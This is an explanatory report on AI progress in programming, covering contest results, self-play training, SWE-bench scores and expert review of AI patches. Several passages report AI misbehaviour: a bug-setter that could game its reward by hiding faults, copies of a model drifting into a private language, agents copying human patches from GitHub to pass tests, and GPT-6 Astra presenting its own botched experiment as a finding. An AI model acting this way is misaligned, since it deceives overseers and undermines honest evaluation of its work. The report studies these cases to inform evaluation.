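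Cai and colleagues accept much of this. In their experiments on five small models, ordinary training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. In a different procedure, they found problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, had a stronger model write solutions to 20 of them, and trained on those solutions before using GRPO. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than in the original models. So a few examples can enable a model to learn from problems on which practice alone would have taught it nothing. But the examples came from a stronger model, and the tests covered only mathematics. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve.

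The distinction between reliability and ability is less clear for long tasks. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the job about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 is practically zero. If training raises each step to 99%, the model completes the job 82% of the time. By Yue and colleagues' measure the job is newly solvable, even though the model could already do every step. They tested single answers, not long jobs, and suggest that interaction over many steps might overcome the limit they found.

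The dispute does weaken the comparison with Go. AlphaGo Zero learned good play entirely from practice, whereas a language model starts with what people have written, and much of the benefit of practice so far may come from using that knowledge reliably. Greater reliability can still be enough to beat people in contests, since human champions don't solve every problem they are capable of solving. A larger model that Ficek and colleagues prepared for IOI 2026 outscored the top contestant in an unofficial run, although it too was trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions.

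### Self-play for code

Wei and colleagues tried to give a coding agent something like AlphaZero's self-play. One language model plays two roles in a real codebase. As the bug-setter, it works out how to run the tests, removes or reverts working code so that some of them fail, and then deletes or weakens tests to hide the damage. As the solver, it gets the damaged code and the original versions of those tests, and tries to fix the code so that all the tests pass.

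The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The bug-setter's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails a set of validity checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s in all other cases

When the solver makes eight attempts, the reward is 0.775 for a bug it fixes once and 0.1 for a bug it fixes four times. The bugs with the highest reward are therefore hard but possible to fix, and they also produce the mix of passes and failures that group-relative training needs.

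The agent's score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. Throughout training, it outscored a copy that learned from human-written bug descriptions and tests. Fresh bugs seem to have mattered, because a model trained only to repair bugs from earlier runs did worse.

However, the contest between the two roles added very little. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the bug-setter only for producing valid bugs, regardless of the solver's success rate, the results were almost as good. They think a single success rate contains too little information for the bug-setter to learn what makes a bug difficult.

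They also explain why more self-play might eventually make things worse. In Go, one side's win is the other's loss, so a program has to play better to beat a copy of itself. But a bug-setter can earn its highest reward without teaching the solver anything. It could write code that fails at random at exactly the rate that maximizes its reward, then scramble the codebase so that the solver can't find the fault. Or it could stick to one narrow kind of task, such as multiplication, and use longer numbers as the solver improves.

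Wei and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the bug-setter close to its original instructions and to a wide range of real code, rather than letting it find its best strategy. In their system, human-written software provides much of the variety that an improving opponent provides in Go.

They don't expect self-play to teach an agent to understand people either. Two copies of a model could develop an efficient private language that no customer would understand. This limits self-play's use for finding out what somebody wants, which is where software work differs most from a contest.

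SWE-Duel comes closer to having a real opponent, because the agents come from different companies and try to defeat each other. A task counts only if a fresh session of the agent that planted the bug repairs it without being told where it is. This rule excludes bugs that nobody could find, but it also prevents agents from setting tasks beyond their own ability to find bugs.

Stronger agents seem to set harder tasks. Minn and colleagues gave one fixed solver tasks written by three successive versions of the language model GLM. The solver failed 6 of the 14 tasks by the newest version and 1 of the 25 by the two older ones. If agents also learned from their duels, the limit on difficulty might rise as they improved, as it does in Go. This remains untested, because Minn and colleagues built SWE-Duel to rank agents and did not train any with it.

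### How fast AI crosses the human range

AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the pace of AI progress, reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to superhuman, from 1957 to 2006. Grace (2020) reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that Go programs took more than 30 years to do the same, becoming superhuman in 2017.

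The starting dates are rough. The chess date comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find, and the Go date rests on informed guesses. The end date for chess comes from comparing the program Rybka's rating of 2902 on a Swedish computer list with Kasparov's 2851. Those ratings come from separate pools of players, but matches between humans and programs point to about the same year.

These figures don't directly contradict the fourth premise, which starts from skilled humans rather than beginners. The next table also uses a later starting point. The early level is that of a beginner in chess and Go, but in programming it is that of a middling entrant in online contests, which DeepMind's AlphaCode reached in 2022.

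| Task | Early level | Strong human level | Past the best humans | Years from strong to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1983, master rating | 2005–2006 | about 22 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2012, strong amateur | 2017 | about 5 |
| Programming contests | 2022 | 2025, IOI gold medal | 2026 | about 1 |

The three strong levels differ in difficulty. The last row starts much nearer the top, because only about one IOI contestant in twelve wins gold, and the contestants are already among the best young programmers in their countries. But choosing a lower level for chess makes little difference. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the best program for home computers was rated 1631 in 1984, and such programs passed the best humans by 2005.

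The fourth premise is not a general rule, since chess is an exception, but we can't estimate from three cases how often it holds. Two of the three crossings were quick, which would be about as likely if a third of all skills had quick crossings (22%) as if nine tenths did (24%). The crossings got faster over time, but computing power, investment and training methods also changed, and three cases are too few to separate their effects.

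Other cases are mixed. AI Impacts found that programs took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman at draughts and about 20 to reach a high professional level at the video game StarCraft. In image classification, they took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, used the slow progress in board games to argue that general AI would probably take some time to get from minimal competence to the level of an AI researcher. She also considered reasons it might go faster. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled. Her very rough estimate for people was 300 points per doubling of brain size, and an AI that worked more like a brain might improve at a similar rate.

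A reader's comment on Grace's post makes a different objection: chess champions differ from beginners mainly in how much they have practised, so AI's slow crossing from one level to the other may be weak evidence about general ability. The commenter would rather know how fast AI passes people when the amount of special training stays fixed. This is a reason to expect language models to cross quickly, since they get broad training before anyone trains them for a particular job.

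Recent test results fit the fourth premise better. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, puts human and AI scores from technical and scientific tests on one scale. The best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the subject in 2025. If the trend continues, they will pass the top human performers in 2027.

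This comparison uses little human data. Most groups have only two to four scores, and the top level is based on a mathematics medallist and a leading player of a geography game, neither of whom was tested on programming. The researchers also left out eight tests, most of them designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. With those included, average people ranked above experts, so a single scale does not describe both humans and AI well. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* (2026), a later version with four scales, found that the best models were only reaching the level of skilled generalists in summer 2026 in agentic work, where a model acts over many steps. Programming jobs are closer to that kind of work than to answering exam questions.

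### Whether superhuman programming follows

The argument works best for tasks that a computer can score. Someone relying on it would have correctly predicted superhuman results in programming contests. It also gives good reason to expect such results soon in other work with a clear numerical goal, such as making a program run faster without changing its output.

To cover programming as a whole, the argument also needs the premise that skills learned on scored tasks carry over to work that nobody can score quickly. The evidence for this is much weaker. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (*Our latest work*, 2026). The six included the two models that led Epoch AI's overall ranking of test results. The tasks included research as well as programming, so the result doesn't measure programming alone.

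An AI company might not need superhuman skill to transfer to every part of programming. Its staff could decide what to build and judge the designs, while agents did all the work that tests can check. That could greatly speed up the company's work even if no agent were superhuman at the whole job. But to count as an Automated Coder, the agents would also have to replace the human programmers' judgement.

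Forecasters who know this evidence well disagree about how far to extrapolate from it. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Another forecaster there expects it to take longer, and thinks that, apart from the numbers in their model, they differ most in their intuitions about whether coding agents will simply keep improving until they reach that level.

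## Programming contests between AI systems and people

Contests are programming's closest equivalent to a title match in chess or Go, because the problems are new and many of the world's best competitive programmers enter. Between 2022 and 2026, AI systems rose from the middle of the field in online contests to first place, ahead of the strongest human finalists.

### How the contests work

The IOI, the contest for school students, sets three problems on each of two days and allows five hours per day. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, split among subtasks, and a contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem. The final score adds up the best result on each subtask across all submissions, so a contestant gets 75 points if one program earns only a 30-point subtask and another earns only a different 45-point subtask.

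Some IOI problems also grade the quality of a solution. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (Alarifi and Alam, 2026) describes one from 2022 in which up to 500 prisoners take turns looking into one of two bags of coins. They can communicate only by rewriting a number on a whiteboard, and one of them must work out which bag holds fewer coins. Strategies that need only small numbers score higher.

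At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours. A problem counts as solved only if the team's program passes every hidden test. Teams are ranked by the number of problems they solve. Ties go to the team with the lower total time, which includes a 20-minute penalty for each wrong submission on a problem the team later solves.

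The Japanese contest site AtCoder holds annual finals in two divisions. For the 2026 finals, AtCoder invited 12 people to each division based on their 2025 results. In the algorithm division, contestants try to find exact solutions to mathematically difficult problems. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), the five problems were worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points.

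The heuristic division sets a single problem, such as planning routes for a fleet of vehicles, that is too hard for any computer to solve perfectly. Contestants compete to find the best answer and can keep improving theirs until time runs out. The 2025 final was 10 hours long (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*, 2025). The 2026 final took two days, with no submissions overnight (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, 2026).

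### From the middle of the field to first place

| Contest | AI system | AI result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online contests, 2022 | AlphaCode | Top 54.3% on average | – |
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI | 49th percentile | – |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2025 | OpenAI | 2nd | Dębiak 1st |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | 6th | Five people ahead |
| ICPC 2025 | Google | 10 of 12 problems | Best team 11 |
| ICPC 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | Best team 11 |
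| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | Sakana AI | 1st | 804 people behind |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2026 | OpenAI | 1st | 12 finalists behind |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points | Best person 4,300 |
| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA | 535.4 points | Best person 498.27 |

DeepMind's AlphaCode generated a very large number of programs for each problem, filtered out the bad ones, and grouped the rest by behavior to submit a varied selection. Its average rank was slightly below the middle of the field in contests with more than 5,000 entrants.

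OpenAI's entry for IOI 2024, o1-ioi, was a version of its reasoning model o1 with extra training on code and hand-built rules for choosing what to submit. It narrowly missed a bronze medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Half of all IOI contestants win a medal, and o1-ioi placed in the 49th percentile. OpenAI's later model o3 scored above the gold threshold on the 2024 problems within the limit of 50 submissions. At IOI 2025 the company's system finished behind only five of the 330 contestants.

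Progress was uneven in 2025. Alarifi and Alam cite a benchmark from olympiad medallists on which the leading models solved none of the hard problems. In the AtCoder heuristic final that year, an OpenAI model led for much of the ten-hour contest until Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known online as Psyho, overtook it. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

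At the ICPC World Finals in Baku in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, more than any of the 139 university teams. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that the system combined GPT-5 with an unreleased model, which chose the programs to submit. GPT-5 wrote the accepted programs for 11 problems, and the unreleased model solved the last one on its ninth submission. Under ICPC rules, eight wrong submissions would add 160 minutes to a team's time, but this would not have changed the ranking, because time only breaks ties and no team solved all 12.

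Google's system, a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, would have placed second. It solved problem C, which no university team solved, but failed on two others that some teams solved. In problem C, liquid flows through a network of ducts into several reservoirs, and the program has to set the ducts so that all the reservoirs fill as fast as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or anywhere in between, so there are infinitely many possible settings.

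*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes how Gemini solved the problem within half an hour. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority. For any fixed set of priorities, a standard technique called dynamic programming finds the best duct settings by building them up from smaller parts of the network. A theorem from game theory shows that the answer to the original problem lies at the priorities that restrict the flow the most. The flow, plotted against the priorities, forms a bowl with a single lowest point, which a program can find by repeatedly discarding part of the range of priorities.

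Between AtCoder's 2025 and 2026 finals, an AI system won a live heuristic contest for the first time. An agent built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI came first in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, which lasted four hours. In May 2025, the agent had placed 21st among about 1,000 people in one of AtCoder's regular online contests, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. Sakana AI says that in Contest 058 the agent used models from several companies and found a method that beat the one the problem-setters had in mind. This single win in an open online contest is weaker evidence than a win over selected finalists would be.

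OpenAI won both divisions of the 2026 AtCoder finals. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem they expected to favour people, but Dębiak wrote that OpenAI "completely demolished human competitors". He told Understanding AI that people would probably have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

The algorithm final the next day was closer for the first few hours. No person had solved more than one problem after two hours, and OpenAI's system had tried problems D and E several times without success. It solved D after about three hours and E later in the seven-hour contest. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had tested. The system had usually solved every problem from earlier finals in under an hour. He said it could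 not have solved most of the 2026 problems six months earlier.

None of the 12 finalists solved problems C or E, though the AI finished C in its first hour. The runner-up's 4,300 points are the sum of the points for A, B and D, so at least one finalist solved D, which took the AI about three hours. As with Gemini in Baku, the problems that were hardest for people were not always the hardest for the AI.

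The last result in the table comes from NVIDIA's system at IOI 2026, held in Tashkent in August. Xu Qiwen of China had the highest score of the nearly 400 contestants, with 498.27 points out of 600, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). NVIDIA's system scored 37 points more. The company ran it during the contest, before the problems became public, but not as an official entrant.

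The ICPC has no 2026 result yet. Its finals were scheduled for 15–20 November 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*, but ICPC now lists them for 4–9 April 2027.

### How NVIDIA's system works

Ficek and colleagues first collected 22,000 problems from 16 families of competitions and from online practice sites. They packaged each problem with its tests and reference solutions, then checked that known correct programs got the expected score and known wrong ones failed. They dropped any problem with inconsistent results, since faulty tests would give a model wrong feedback during training.

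The researchers then trained their models to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions to these problems. They collected more solutions for the harder problems, and in some examples the stronger model improved an earlier attempt. They further trained only the smaller of their two models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, because reinforcement learning on the larger one was too expensive.

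The rest of the work happens during the contest, in a procedure called GenCorrect. It runs for up to five rounds, each with four steps:

1. **Generate.** The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system discards those that don't compile or are otherwise invalid.
2. **Cluster.** The system picks ten programs that differ as much as possible and assigns each remaining program to the one it most resembles. It then takes the most promising program from each of the ten groups.
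3. **Submit.** The judge runs those ten programs and returns a score for each subtask.
4. **Refine.** The model gets the best scores so far and three earlier programs as references, and writes the next 200.

Five rounds of ten submissions use up the IOI's limit of 50. Clustering matters because the 200 programs may contain only a few different ideas, and submitting ten versions of the same idea would waste nine submissions.

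To choose a varied ten, the system repeatedly adds the program c with the largest value of

min over z in C of (1 − sim(c, z))

Here C is the set of programs already chosen, and sim measures how alike two programs are, from 0 to 1. Suppose the system has chosen X and Y. Candidate P has a similarity of 0.9 to X and 0.2 to Y, so its distances are 0.1 and 0.8, and the smaller is 0.1. Candidate Q has similarities of 0.5 and 0.4, so its smaller distance is 0.5. The system picks Q because P, although very different from Y, is nearly a copy of X.

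The references for the next round help the model keep the subtasks it has already solved, work on the ones it hasn't, and try approaches that still differ from each other. The IOI adds up the best result on each subtask, so a program that solves one unsolved subtask is useful even if it fails on all the others.

For the live run, the researchers increased the final round to 1,000 programs per problem. They had the model write 50 programs to generate test inputs and others to check whether the inputs were valid, stopping once they had 100 usable inputs. The system ran every candidate program on these inputs, ranked the results with a scoring script that the model had also written, and submitted the top ten.

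The team also compressed the model by storing its numbers less precisely. On IOI 2025 problems, this and related changes lowered its average score on a single attempt from 59.4% to 52.8%, but made each chip produce text 3.7 times as fast. The team accepted the lower score per attempt so that the model could make more attempts.

### How much came from training and how much from test-time compute

Ficek and colleagues measured the effect of each stage on the IOI 2025 problems, where a gold medal required 438.3 points. The scores below predate the changes made for the live run.

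| Stage | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt per problem | 130 | 273 |
| After imitation, one attempt | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt | 291 | – |
| After the first GenCorrect round | 361 | 344 |
| After five GenCorrect rounds | 468 | 502 |

The smaller model gained 338 points, 161 from training and 177, or slightly more than half, from test-time compute. The larger model gained 229 points, of which 198, or 86%, came from test-time compute. The larger model was already strong when this project began, and these figures exclude any gains from NVIDIA's earlier training.

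Neither model would have won gold with a single attempt per problem, but extra attempts did not make up for a lack of training. The original smaller model scored 272 when it was given 200 attempts and its best result on every subtask was counted. The trained version scored 461 under the same conditions.

Comparing the score of 461 with GenCorrect's also shows the value of refinement. The researchers reached 461 only by scoring all 200 programs for each problem, four times as many as the IOI allows. GenCorrect reached 468 with 50 submissions, although it chose them from up to 1,000 programs it had generated.

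Feedback from the judge seems to matter a great deal. The four rounds after the first added 108 points for the smaller model and 158 for the larger. Repeated rounds helped less on the ICPC 2025 problems, where the judge reports only whether a program passed. On average, the smaller model went from 8.6 solved problems to 9.4, and the larger from 9.0 to 9.6. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a pass or fail result gives the model too little information.

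### Whether the comparison is fair

The most obvious difference between the AI systems and the people is computing power. NVIDIA's live run used up to 760 of its GB300 processors. Ten hours of contest time would therefore take at most 7,600 processor-hours, which would cost $38,000 at an assumed price of $5 an hour. The system could write 1,800 programs per problem, or 10,800 in all. If these were as long as the model's attempts at the 2025 problems, they would total about 900 million tokens (word fragments). A contestant has one computer and writes perhaps a few dozen programs.

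Ficek and colleagues accept that the resources in this comparison were not equal. Other evidence suggests that some recent models still fall short of the best contestants when limited to one attempt per problem. Under that limit, GLM-5.2, the best model Ficek and colleagues tested on the IOI 2025 problems, averaged 396 points, below the gold threshold.

Alarifi and Alam gave GPT-5.5 three IOI problems, collected 81 separate answers to each, and submitted each answer once, without corrections. The average scores were about 67, 31 and 25 out of 100. The model beat the average contestant on one problem but scored below the average gold medallist on all three. The test understates what the model can do, because the researchers ran the model at medium reasoning effort and picked problems where better solutions earn more points. Still, the test shows how much a contest result depends on the system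 around the model.

The 2026 results show that an AI system can beat the best people within the contest's time and submission limits, but not that a language model can do so with one attempt or on a similar budget. Deep Blue also needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov, and its victory still counted.

The number of attempts doesn't fully explain the AI's advantage, though critics also complain that thousands of parallel attempts are bound to turn up a solution eventually. If it did, a large group of strong people working separately should also have done well. But between them, the 12 AtCoder finalists solved only problems A, B and D, worth 4,300 points, while OpenAI's system scored 8,300. The 139 teams at ICPC 2025 solved 11 of the 12 problems between them. The AtCoder finalists might have done better as a team, since they couldn't share ideas during the contest.

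OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder finals in 2025 and 2026, so the organisers had a financial tie to one of the competitors. There is no sign that this affected the result. The organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour people and offered 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the AI and finished first. A sponsor could still benefit in ways outsiders wouldn't see, such as by influencing the format. The IOI result helps address this concern because another company achieved it, at a contest with different problem-setters.

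NVIDIA's run has a different weakness. The IOI did not supervise it, so readers have to trust the company that nobody helped the system and that the run followed the rules. NVIDIA plans to release the model and the code for running it. If it does, other people could check whether the system scores about as well on the 2026 problems, but not what happened during the contest.

The researchers ran the standard version of GenCorrect five more times after the contest. It scored 521.7 points on average, with a range from 495.0 to 545.8, so the live score of 535.4 was not a fluke. The average was higher than the 498.27 points scored by Xu, the best contestant, but the lowest of the five scores was not.

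The AtCoder finals were better supervised in one respect, since OpenAI's system competed in an announced exhibition match as part of the event. Supervision at ICPC 2025 was somewhere in between. The organisers confirmed that Google's solutions were correct, but Lin and Cheng note that this confirmation did not cover the system or how Google had run it.

Less is known about how OpenAI's system worked. Minaiev described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it that adds test-time compute, and said it had no internet access. This description doesn't include how many processors the system used or how many programs it wrote, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its wins cost a few hundred dollars or a few million. NVIDIA's paper shows that a published method can also beat the best contestant, but at a different contest, so it gives little indication of what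 OpenAI's results cost.

The objections about sponsorship, supervision and secrecy each apply to some of the 2026 results, but none applies equally to all three. For all three to be misleading in the same direction, two companies would have to have gained improper advantages at two unrelated contests. The simpler explanation, that AI systems are now better than the best people at these contests, is much more likely. The objection about resources still holds, as does a narrower one about time. The finalists who failed to solve problems C and E had seven hours. With a week they might have solved both, and Dębiak's estimate for the heuristic problem was in days.

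Contests also test AI systems less severely than matches between opponents do. In Go, Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness by training a program to look for it. Contestants can't do this, because they never interact with the AI and can only try to outscore it. The problem-setters could look for weaknesses, and at the 2026 heuristic final they tried to favour people, but they had not had months of practice against the system. Someone with that much practice might find kinds of problem that still defeat it.

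### What contests leave out

Contestants have no old code to maintain, and they know that a solution exists and will run within the time limit, whereas programmers at work often have to find out whether a task is possible. Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply outside competitive programming.

The biggest difference between these contests and most software jobs is the judge, which scores each submission. NVIDIA's system sent it 50 programs per problem, most of them at least partly wrong, and learned from the scores. At the IOI, the only penalty for a wrong submission is losing one of the 50 chances. In the tests on the 2025 problems, more than two thirds of the larger model's improvement came from the rounds that used this feedback. Most software jobs have no ready-made score to learn from, and some wrong attempts would do serious damage, such as a change that deletes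 customers' data.

Other contests come closer to ordinary engineering. In ISUCON, a Japanese competition, contestants get a working web service and have eight hours to make it run as fast as they can. *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* (whywaita, 2026), a review by one of the problem-setters, describes that year's service, a photo-sharing network with users in Asia, Europe and America. It already ran on five servers with different roles, so contestants had to understand an existing system before they could improve it. The organisers did not limit the use of AI, and the problem-setters included far more components than in earlier years because they expected contestants with coding agents to cope. The contest still differed from ordinary engineering because contestants knew exactly what the score would reward and could abandon the service after the eight hours.

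## Software engineering benchmarks and expert review of AI code

Programming contests don't involve existing code, so researchers measure ordinary software work with tasks taken from real projects. The best-known collection is SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023. In each task, the AI must fix a problem that a human programmer has already fixed, and automated tests check its solution.

### How a repository benchmark works

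A repository holds a software project's code and a record of every change to it. In an open-source project, anyone can report a bug by filing an issue or propose a fix, called a pull request or patch. The maintainers, who run the project, decide whether to merge the patch into the code. Because the record is public, benchmark builders can restore the code as it stood before a fix and ask a model to write its own fix.

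SWE-bench gives the model the issue and the original code, but not the human fix or the tests that came with it. As Epoch AI explains, the grader then runs two sets of tests on the model's patch. The first set failed because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed. The second set passed before and should still pass if the patch has not broken anything else the tests cover.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) includes an easy-to-follow task from a small collection that METR built in much the same way. The task is to add a new function to stdlib, a large JavaScript library, rather than to fix a bug. The function should cut a piece out of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them.

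JavaScript's built-in function counts storage units instead, and a single emoji can take up many units. The emoji for a family of four takes 11, two for each person and one for each of the three invisible characters that join them. Suppose the text is a tulip, a family and a pointing hand, and a program asks for the piece from position 1 up to position 2, counting from 0. The new function should return the whole family, but the built-in one returns half of the tulip.

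The maintainers' version came with 26 test cases. METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet the issue and the old code but not the tests. In one test, the code must return the part of "hello" from position −5 to −2, where negative positions count from the end. The agent's code finds the four breaks between letters, calculates that there are five characters, converts the positions to 0 and 3, and correctly returns "hel".

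The agent's code also checks for texts with zero characters, but this check can never succeed because the code always counts at least one character. It also rejects inputs of the wrong type, which the human version doesn't. Neither check changes the answers to the test cases, so the tests can't detect them, but a maintainer reading the code could object to both.

### Scores since 2023

When SWE-bench came out, the best model tested solved about 2% of the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked, partly to remove tests that would reject valid fixes. Leading models solved 40 to 52% of this subset in early 2025 and 70 to 75% by August.

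In February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Verified uses only Python, while Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

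Scores are much lower on code that models can't have seen. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks from companies' private code, such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. Claude Fable 5.1 had the top score in September 2026, at 38.8%. The scores may be lower partly because the code is private, but the tasks also seem harder, and they often involve several connected services. Because there are only ten tasks, each one accounts for up to ten percentage points of a model's score.

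### What weakens the scores

The answers to public benchmarks can end up in training data, a problem called contamination. Language models learn from large amounts of public code, which may include the human-written fix for a SWE-bench bug. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination as a reason for dropping the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

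The Decoder points out that OpenAI may also have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate its rivals' scores. But one of the three models was OpenAI's own.

Contamination can affect rankings even if it doesn't account for most of a score. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the tasks unaided and has memorized the fixes for a random tenth of them all. It will score 73%. The three extra points are small compared with a rise from 2% to above 70%, but companies have competed over leads of a point or two. Pro's public tasks could be contaminated in the same way, because anyone can read them.

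Some tests are also too narrow and fail good fixes, for example by requiring an exact error message that the issue never mentioned. METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 issues in Verified and found one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests. The sample was small and not random. Epoch AI also judged the benchmark's error rate to be fairly low, but OpenAI later concluded that Verified had fundamental design problems and no longer gave a useful signal.

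Those judgements can be reconciled, because a fixed number of bad tests causes a larger share of failures as scores rise. If the tests for 5% of tasks reject every valid fix, they cause one in twelve of the failures of a model that scores 40%, a quarter for a model that scores 80%, and more than half for a model that scores above 90%.

Some agents pass the tests without doing the work. In METR's 2025 study, the agent several times found the human's patch on the code-hosting site GitHub, and METR excluded those runs. METR also checked that no agent had written code that merely recognised the test inputs, though writing such code would have been hard because the tests were hidden. If the tests leave out the case that matters, an agent can also pass without cheating even though its patch doesn't solve the problem, and detecting this takes someone who knows the code.

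### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

METR's 2025 study covered 18 issues that had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's patches passed all the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged without changes.

All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting faults. One did not correctly make the change requested in the issue. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch acceptable, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole job. The estimate is rough, and the two projects have stricter standards than much everyday software.

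In March 2026, METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and METR told them to ignore missing tests.

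Reviewers disagree with each other, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%, meaning that the maintainers accepted its patches half as often as the human ones.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Claude 4.5 Sonnet could complete tasks about 50 minutes long half the time when success meant passing the tests, but only tasks about 8 minutes long when it meant acceptance by the maintainers.

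The maintainers rejected some patches for breaking other code or failing to fix the bug, and others for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet later improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was well behind both on that measure.

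These results probably understate what the same models could do in normal use. A human programmer usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the patch, whereas each agent had one attempt. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. On the other hand, the maintainers knew that every AI patch had passed the tests, and the bugs were small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average.

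METR's data don't settle whether the gap is shrinking:

| Project | Average gap, in points | Change in the gap per year | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | +21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest | 43.1 | +23.7 | 10.5 |
| All three | 24.2 | +9.6 | 5.5 |

The gap between test scores and acceptance rates grew overall because test scores rose faster. But it shrank for scikit-learn, and the overall growth fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR left out GPT-5, which did not lead this benchmark when it was released. The size of the gap is therefore much better established than whether it is growing or shrinking. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old, so the 24-point figure may not hold for the models of late 2026.

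### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether six models could do its staff's work, only part of which is programming. The 11 tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

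Epoch AI graded the models' work against lists of what it would require from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier requirements. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

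The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needs judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do. The code ran, so a test that only checked whether the experiment finished would have passed the work.

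Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None met its employee standard, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports an average of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

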